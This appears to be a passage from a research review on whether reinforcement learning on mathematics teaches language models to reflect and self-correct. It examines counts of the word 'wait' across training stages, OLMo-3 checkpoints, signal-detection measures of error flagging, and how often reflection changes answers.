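*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* also tests whether a developer can use instructions to steer what reinforcement learning brings out. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B each trained under a different instruction: to think, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or list relevant examples. All five beat the base model's average of 40.6% over five benchmarks, and the copy told to list examples scored highest, at 47.6%.

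The training mostly strengthened the behavior each copy was told to use, so the copy told to plan planned the most. But after training, the copy told to list examples listed fewer than any other copy, and the one told to write code often reasoned in ordinary language and then wrote in the code section that no code was necessary.

None of the five instructions told the model to check or reconsider its work. After reinforcement learning, the model was more accurate but generally verified and backtracked less often than the base model did with the same instructions. An instruction to check every answer would be an easy way to raise the rate of reflection before reinforcement learning, but this study did not test one.

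### Problems at the right difficulty

Training problems that are too hard or too easy can hide a model's potential. Mistral-7B-v0.1 collapsed on hard problems, while Qwen2.5-7B gained the least from easy ones, and its responses became shorter. Park and colleagues found something similar in Countdown. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on three-number puzzles, it never got past the formatting reward in three runs, but it succeeded in all three runs when trained only on four-number puzzles. One explanation is that a model can solve many easy puzzles by a lucky guess, so searching earns little extra reward.

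The number of rollouts per problem also matters. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-Small-24B scored about six points higher after 100 steps with 32 rollouts than with 8, and training with 1 or 4 was unstable. Both Countdown studies in which Llama did badly normally used 4. Showing that a base model cannot learn to reflect would require varying the reward, prompt, problems and number of rollouts, and none of these studies varied all of them for the same model.

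### When rewarding right answers reduces reflection

Reinforcement learning can also reduce reflection that a model already shows. In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on traces in which it criticises and refines its own steps. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the share of critique and refinement steps in its reasoning fell from 34.6% to 26.6%, and the share of steps that refined earlier work fell from 2.7% to 1.2%.

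A falling share isn't necessarily a loss, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to criticise. The trained model also outperformed one that had never seen such traces. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding right answers will reliably make self-correction more common, because here it had plenty of examples to work with and made them rarer.

Xi and colleagues then made two changes. They started half of the rollouts in the middle of an existing solution, just after a wrong step, so the model had to notice the error and recover. They also gave larger rewards for long correct answers and larger penalties for long wrong ones. With only the larger rewards, the model padded its responses and its accuracy fell. Critical and refining steps rose to 46.0% of the reasoning, and Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B scored seven to eight points higher than with ordinary reinforcement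 learning.

Starting rollouts after an error addresses the weakness identified in the theory of exploration. In ordinary zero-RL, a model has to make a mistake, notice it and repair it within a single rollout before it can be rewarded for the repair. A restart begins after the mistake, so many more rollouts test whether the model can recover. The gains come from combining restarts with length rewards in a model that had already learned to criticise itself, so this experiment can't establish whether restarts alone would produce self-correction in an untouched base model.

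### Self-correction in Korean

A model can correct itself in one language and not in another, so researchers can compare the two cases within a single set of weights. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve problems while checking carefully for errors. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 68% of the time in English and 35% in Korean. The gap was much smaller on general questions, so the model could read Korean well enough but had trouble reasoning from it.

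They then trained three models with GRPO in Korean. To test for self-correction, they gave each model its own wrong solutions to 100 problems from each of two benchmarks and counted how often it found the mistake and fixed it. Reinforcement learning alone left the rates low. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also gained at most 1.4 points in accuracy.

To repair the model, the researchers looked for neurons whose removal most changed its processing of Korean, and retrained only about 100 of them. These were in the early layers, where the model seems to convert Korean into a largely English internal form. They trained on up to 1,000 solutions that contained self-corrections and moved from English through a mixture of the two languages into Korean. After the same reinforcement learning, most of the rates were far higher.

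| Model | Benchmark (in Korean) | Fixed after reinforcement learning alone (%) | Fixed after retraining and reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 4 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 6 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 7 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 29 | 68 |

Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that the retraining connected Korean to reasoning the models could already do in English. That is plausible, given how few neurons they changed. If so, reinforcement learning is poor even at transferring a habit from one language to another. But the retraining text was full of self-corrections, many of them in Korean, so the models may have learned to self-correct by imitating them. Retraining on solutions that switch languages in the same way but contain no mistakes would distinguish the two explanations.

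It's also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The study has no results from this test for either the retrained or the original models before reinforcement learning, so the retraining could account for almost all of the 60%. The paper doesn't specify whether the Llama and Qwen2.5 models were base or chat models, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining than its title suggests.

### What it means to lack a behaviour

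Guo and colleagues' run on Qwen2-Math-7B and the report of self-verification emerging at the trillion-parameter scale also seem to favour discovery. But neither result has a starting rate for reflection, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was new or was rare and became common.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports starting rates, but a benchmark rate near zero does not mean that the behaviour has zero probability. If a behaviour appears in 0.6% of responses, a test of 500 responses has about a 5% chance of missing it completely, yet a training run of this size would sample it thousands of times.

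The sampling method can hide much more reflection than that. For most of the base models' accuracy scores, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The paper doesn't make clear whether they also used it when counting reflective behaviour. Suppose a model gives "wait" a probability of 20% after every mistake and some other word 50%. With greedy decoding, it never writes "wait". Reinforcement learning samples tokens according to their probabilities, so there the model would write "wait" after one mistake in five. A model can therefore appear to lack reflection in the test and still show plenty of it early in training.

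Park and colleagues measured a starting rate far more thoroughly, but for an arithmetic pattern rather than reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown after removing the puzzles built on 15 of the 114 possible solution patterns. One of the removed patterns divides a number by a sum and adds another number, as in 24 ÷ (3 + 5) + 7 = 10. The base model used this pattern 18 times in about 1.17 million responses (1,024 to each of 1,140 test puzzles), and never on a puzzle that called for it. After reinforcement learning, it used the pattern 2,445 times, including 619 times where it was the right solution.

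Reinforcement learning made a pattern more than 100 times as common, although the base model had used it in only about one in 65,000 responses and no training puzzles were designed to require it. Some of the puzzles may have had a second solution of this form, so the model could have had a little direct practice. Still, this is good evidence that training can build a nearly absent skill from parts it strengthens elsewhere, as it would have to do for self-correction under the discovery account. But division and addition are easier to practise separately than noticing a mistake and repairing it.

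A similar count for reflection would have to cover even more responses. One hundred iterations of *SimpleRL-Zoo* training produce about 819,000 rollouts. To be reasonably sure that the base model would average less than one example of self-correction in that many rollouts, researchers would need to sample about 2.5 million of its responses, using the same sampling settings as in training, and find no self-correction. None of the studies above checked nearly that many responses for reflection.

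## Where the word "wait" enters a model's training, and what it signals

Counting a single word in millions of responses takes a program far less work than reading them for signs of reflection. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in solutions by 120 models and in checkpoints from the training of several of them. The word nearly always came from training text rather than reinforcement learning. These counts are weaker evidence about self-correction than reading the responses would be, because a model can correct itself without writing "wait" or write it without correcting anything.

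### Two ways to train the same base model

The researchers counted every spelling of "wait" in the models' solutions to MATH-500 problems and treated the word as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. They then looked at 18 zero-RL runs, including four of their own, that began from Qwen2.5, Mistral or Qwen3 base models in which it was absent. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs.

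Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models that began without the word "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards, and the median was 3.54. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote it 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and tended to open sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead.

| Base model | Further training | MATH-500 before (%) | MATH-500 after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
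|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8 | 91.4 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 35.8 | 89.5 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4 | 75.8 | under 0.01 |
| Phi-4 | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 82.0 | 93.0 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2 | 79.0 | 0.29 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they share a base model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. After fine-tuning on traces, it wrote the word about once every 300 tokens, with similar accuracy. A model can therefore become very good at these problems while almost never writing "wait".

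The base model's two starting scores differ because the prompts differed. Some of the 42.9-point gain must come from the models learning to answer in the expected format, so the gain overstates how much they improved at mathematics.

Kou and colleagues excluded released models that scored less than half of their published accuracy or often ran out of space. They added this rule after seeing some early results, which could have biased the outcome, but "wait" is still absent in 22 of 23 runs when the excluded ones are counted.

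### The run in which the word appeared

The exception was General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, roughly a hundredfold increase, although a single occurrence is too few to estimate the starting rate precisely. Many of the new uses look like real self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The model also kept using the word under other sampling settings.

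This shows that reinforcement learning can turn a very rare marker into a regular one. The base model already produced the marker occasionally. At its rate, 100,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 230 occurrences, enough for training to reinforce. Kou and colleagues suspect the marker was latent in the base model, because one stage of Qwen3's pretraining used extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. They don't know whether that text included reasoning traces.

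"Wait" didn't spread in the other runs, although under the growth formula for rare behaviours it could have. Finding no "wait" in some 400,000 tokens is compatible with a starting rate as high as General-Reasoner's. Presumably the word did little to raise the reward, or other words served the same purpose.

The training recipe also seems to matter. When Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO to Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 in the first 200 steps, then fell back to 0.03 by step 400. With General-Reasoner's recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04, just under the threshold.

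### How OLMo-3 acquired the word

Most developers publish only a finished base model, but OLMo-3's developers also released checkpoints from each earlier stage. This made it possible to date the arrival of "wait" in the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Stage just completed | MATH-500 (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7 | 4.03 |
| Training on long documents (finished base model) | 51.2 | 4.94 |
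| Zero-RL | 84.9 | 12.68 |

The word "wait" became about a hundred times as common during mid-training. According to *Olmo 3*, the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture contained nine collections of thinking traces, totalling about 8.3 billion tokens. One of the largest, with 1.87 billion tokens, came from the reasoning model QwQ. For two new collections, the developers had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write traces that use skills such as evaluation and backtracking, partly because of Gandhi and colleagues' results on Countdown.

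The developers added the traces to prepare the base model for later reasoning training, including zero-RL. The traces made up about a twelfth of the mixture, which was apparently enough to teach OLMo-3 to write "wait". After mid-training, it used the word on mathematics problems slightly more often than the typical model fine-tuned only on traces.

The timing fits the imitation account well, but it can't prove that the traces were responsible. The same stage also added a large amount of mathematics, code and question answering, as well as 5 billion tokens of web pages that the developers collected between September 2024 and June 2025, when output from reasoning models was already spreading online. Before mid-training, the model also solved almost no problems, so it may have written few solutions with anything to reconsider.

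Not every "wait" was a reconsideration. A panel of annotators with doctoral-level training read 27 occurrences from each of the first two stages and judged 2 to be reflective after pretraining and 15 after mid-training. If these small samples are representative, reflective uses grew even faster than uses of the word overall, but nearly half of the occurrences after mid-training were not reflective.

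The previous generation, OLMo-2, had no such stage. Its 7B base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the chat models made from it never wrote it. Yet Shah and colleagues found that OLMo-2 checkpoints could often fix a planted error when the prompt supplied "Wait,", so they had some ability to correct errors even though they almost never used the word to start a correction.

### Reinforcement learning can multiply the word or remove it

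OLMo-3's zero-RL run raised the rate of "wait" from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 at step 1,900, and the rate then fell to about 12 by the end. In MiMo-7B, another base model that already wrote the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under its own developers' zero-RL. Researchers who looked only at these runs and not at the base models might have concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the models to reflect.

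More frequent use of "wait" did not always come with more reconsideration. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved both before and after training, its use of "wait" rose from 10 times to 36, in solutions of fairly similar length. The base model questioned a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the trained model restated a value that was already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1."). Across all solutions, sentences beginning with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common.

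The measured rate also depends heavily on how the researchers sample. At a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model. Almost 30% of the trained model's responses hit the length limit, so some may have been stuck in repetition.

Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO for 400 steps. The word's frequency fell to 0.81 times its starting rate, whereas in the developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. A variant with a small penalty for moving away from the base model ended at 0.97 times. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't necessarily make an inherited marker more common, even in a model that uses it very often.

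In another experiment, reinforcement learning removed "wait" from a model's output, although the researchers had predicted that it would amplify the word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with it, after which the model used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model didn't use it once in more than 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

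The drop could be a result of pressure to shorten responses. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so training favored shorter ones, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate still fell from 7.45 to under 0.01. This makes length a much less likely explanation, although 23.3% of the responses still hit the limit at the start, so some pressure to shorten them remained.

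They also replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same solutions. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the added "Next," openings too, keeping about 12%. Part of the loss may therefore come from a general tendency to drop recently learned habits, but "wait" declined far more.

This appears to conflict with the Countdown experiments, in which reinforcement learning strengthened the backtracking and verification that priming had given Llama. The likely reason is that these behaviors were useful in Countdown, where a model that notices a missed target and tries again earns more reward. The mathematics examples used "wait" only to open sentences in correct solutions, so the model may have picked up the word without learning when reconsidering would help. If so, the word had little effect on the reward except by using up space.

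### How well "wait" signals an error

A model that writes "wait" more often could be detecting more errors or raising more false alarms. Kou and colleagues used their planted-error test to distinguish the two. The hit rate is how often OLMo-3 writes "wait" soon after the faulty opening steps, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so after the correct ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these rates into two measures. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero:

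> sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means that the model is equally likely to write "wait" after right and wrong steps, and a higher value means that the word more reliably distinguishes wrong steps from right ones. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against writing "wait", so a higher c means that the word appears less often after both kinds of step.

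| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the trained model, z(73.7%) is 0.63 and z(25.4%) is −0.66, so d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29. The model became better at telling faulty steps from correct ones, and also more likely to write "wait" after either.

The rise in d′ is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a part of self-correction. It is more credible because Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that "wait" would lose its connection with errors. But this model had already picked up the habit in mid-training, so the result shows only that reinforcement learning can refine an existing habit. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it records whether the model objects, not whether it corrects the error.

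Even after training, a "wait" is weak evidence of an error where errors are rare. If one step in 20 were wrong, then out of 1,000 steps the trained model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and about 241 of the 950 right ones. Only 13% of its "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. If half of the steps were wrong, the trained model's figure would be 74%. To judge whether a "wait" signals an error, a reader therefore needs to know how often that model errs and how readily it writes the word.

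### When a judge gets the trend wrong

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main judge that Kou and colleagues used, got OLMo-3's trend backwards. Its labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the experts' labels showed them rising.

To arrive at 26.0% for the base model's text, the judge must have flagged about a quarter of the sentences in which the experts saw no revision. It made fewer such mistakes on the trained model's text, so a real increase looked like a decrease.

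An ordinary check of the judge's accuracy wouldn't have revealed this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.64, which many researchers would accept. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored only slightly higher, at 0.71, yet its labels rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, in line with the experts'. In a different task, the main judge caught only about 27% of the revisions that the experts found.

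The audit is small, and the true share after training could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. It also didn't test GPT-4o, which labelled behaviours for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, or GPT-4o-mini, which labelled them for Gandhi and colleagues. It therefore doesn't justify reversing their findings. It does show that such studies need human labels for text from both before and after training, because a judge can be fairly accurate overall and still make different mistakes on the two kinds of text.

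### Reflection without "wait"

A model can often verify its work or backtrack while rarely writing "wait". GPT-4o labelled about half of Mistral-Small-24B's responses after zero-RL as containing verification or backtracking, but Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model. The few real uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer, and the other matches were in garbled text.

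GPT-4o's labels were generous, but some of the passages were clearly reflective, and a count of "wait" would miss nearly all of them.

Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes for "wait", such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, and found that none had replaced it. But of the sentence openings that matched their list of possible revision markers, more than 99% were "however". They treat "however" as an ordinary connective, which it often is, but it can also introduce a correction, as in "However, this value doesn't satisfy the second equation". They don't report how often it did.

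In the 18 runs, reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word "wait", but it may still have introduced self-correction that uses different words. No one has counted the successful corrections in those runs by hand.

### Whether later reflection changes the answer

Another approach ignores the wording and records whether a model's answer changes. *First Try Matters*, from October 2025, applies it to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The data are 3,427 responses from each model to problems in five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marks every line that proposes an answer, and everything after the first proposal counts as reflection. People who checked 426 of these marks agreed with 94% of them.

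In more than 90% of the reflections, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was usually below 2%. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reinforcement learning seems to have done little to make later reflection more useful. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning can start the habit of reflecting.

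These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because strong models have few wrong answers to fix. The researchers trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it proposed an answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the detector always stopped in the right place, 19.1% of the first answers were wrong, and continuing would have raised accuracy by a net 3.8 points, equal to about a fifth of those errors. The true share may be smaller, since stopping too early in some cases would exaggerate the loss.

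The method also misses corrections that come before the first proposed answer, which may be numerous on hard problems, where that answer comes late.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, include changes of approach anywhere in a response. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. They then collected more than a million responses from checkpoints throughout training. GPT-4o marked those in which the model visibly switched to a different approach.

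Such shifts occurred in only 6.31% of responses and did not become more common with training. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of responses with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. This comparison is misleading because it mixes the three tasks, and the model shifted most often in Rush Hour, where it solved almost nothing with or without a shift.

The results for mathematics alone are more informative:

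| Model | Responses with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04 | 28.2 | 45.7 |

Part of the gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem the model was solving, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. The rest may arise because models change approach when an attempt is already failing, as with "Let's recheck" in OLMo2-1B. In the fifth of responses where the model was least certain of its next tokens, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

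The rates are also low because the researchers counted a shift only if the response contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually", so they would have missed much of what Mistral did. They also report inconsistent figures for DeepSeek-R1, no more than 0.25% in the text but 4.96% in a table. Reinforcement learning raised their main model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. The study is good evidence that visible changes of approach did not drive this small improvement, but it can't show whether they do so in runs where accuracy doubles.

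### Reconsidering on request

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsider. After each response, they queried the model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, which they take as evidence that the model was not just changing answers at random.

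The request led the model to fix 23.3% of its wrong answers and spoil nearly the same share of its right ones, 22.8%. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, as the formula for when reflection helps would predict. If a model that started at 66% accuracy had the same two rates, the request would lower its accuracy by about 7 points.

This helps explain why the same word can raise accuracy in one study and lower it in another. It also means a weak model may gain more from reconsidering than a strong one, even if neither can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. The experiment didn't include a second attempt without the instruction, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

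### Base models that still lack the word

Base models suitable for testing the discovery account are becoming harder to find. MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens before any reinforcement learning, and all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it about once or twice per 1,000. If one of these models begins to reflect more during further training, it may only be doing more of what it already did.

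Older base models such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Small-24B still lack the word "wait", but Qwen2.5 often writes "double-check" and "re-evaluate", so it does show self-correction. The reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues traced all used English mathematics and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they leave out DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the 671-billion-parameter model that started the debate.

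OLMo-3's public training data makes a better test practical. Researchers could repeat the mid-training with the 8.3 billion tokens of traces replaced by ordinary worked solutions, then apply the same zero-RL. They would also have to search the remaining text for traces copied from the web. They couldn't use the checkpoint from before mid-training, because it solves almost nothing and would earn almost no reward. The experiment is feasible because the developers have already trained a version without traces or instruction data to compare benchmark scores, and two mid-training runs of the much larger 32-billion-parameter model took them only about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs. The main expense may be human labelling, which is needed because counting "wait" would again miss any model that had learned to correct itself in other words.
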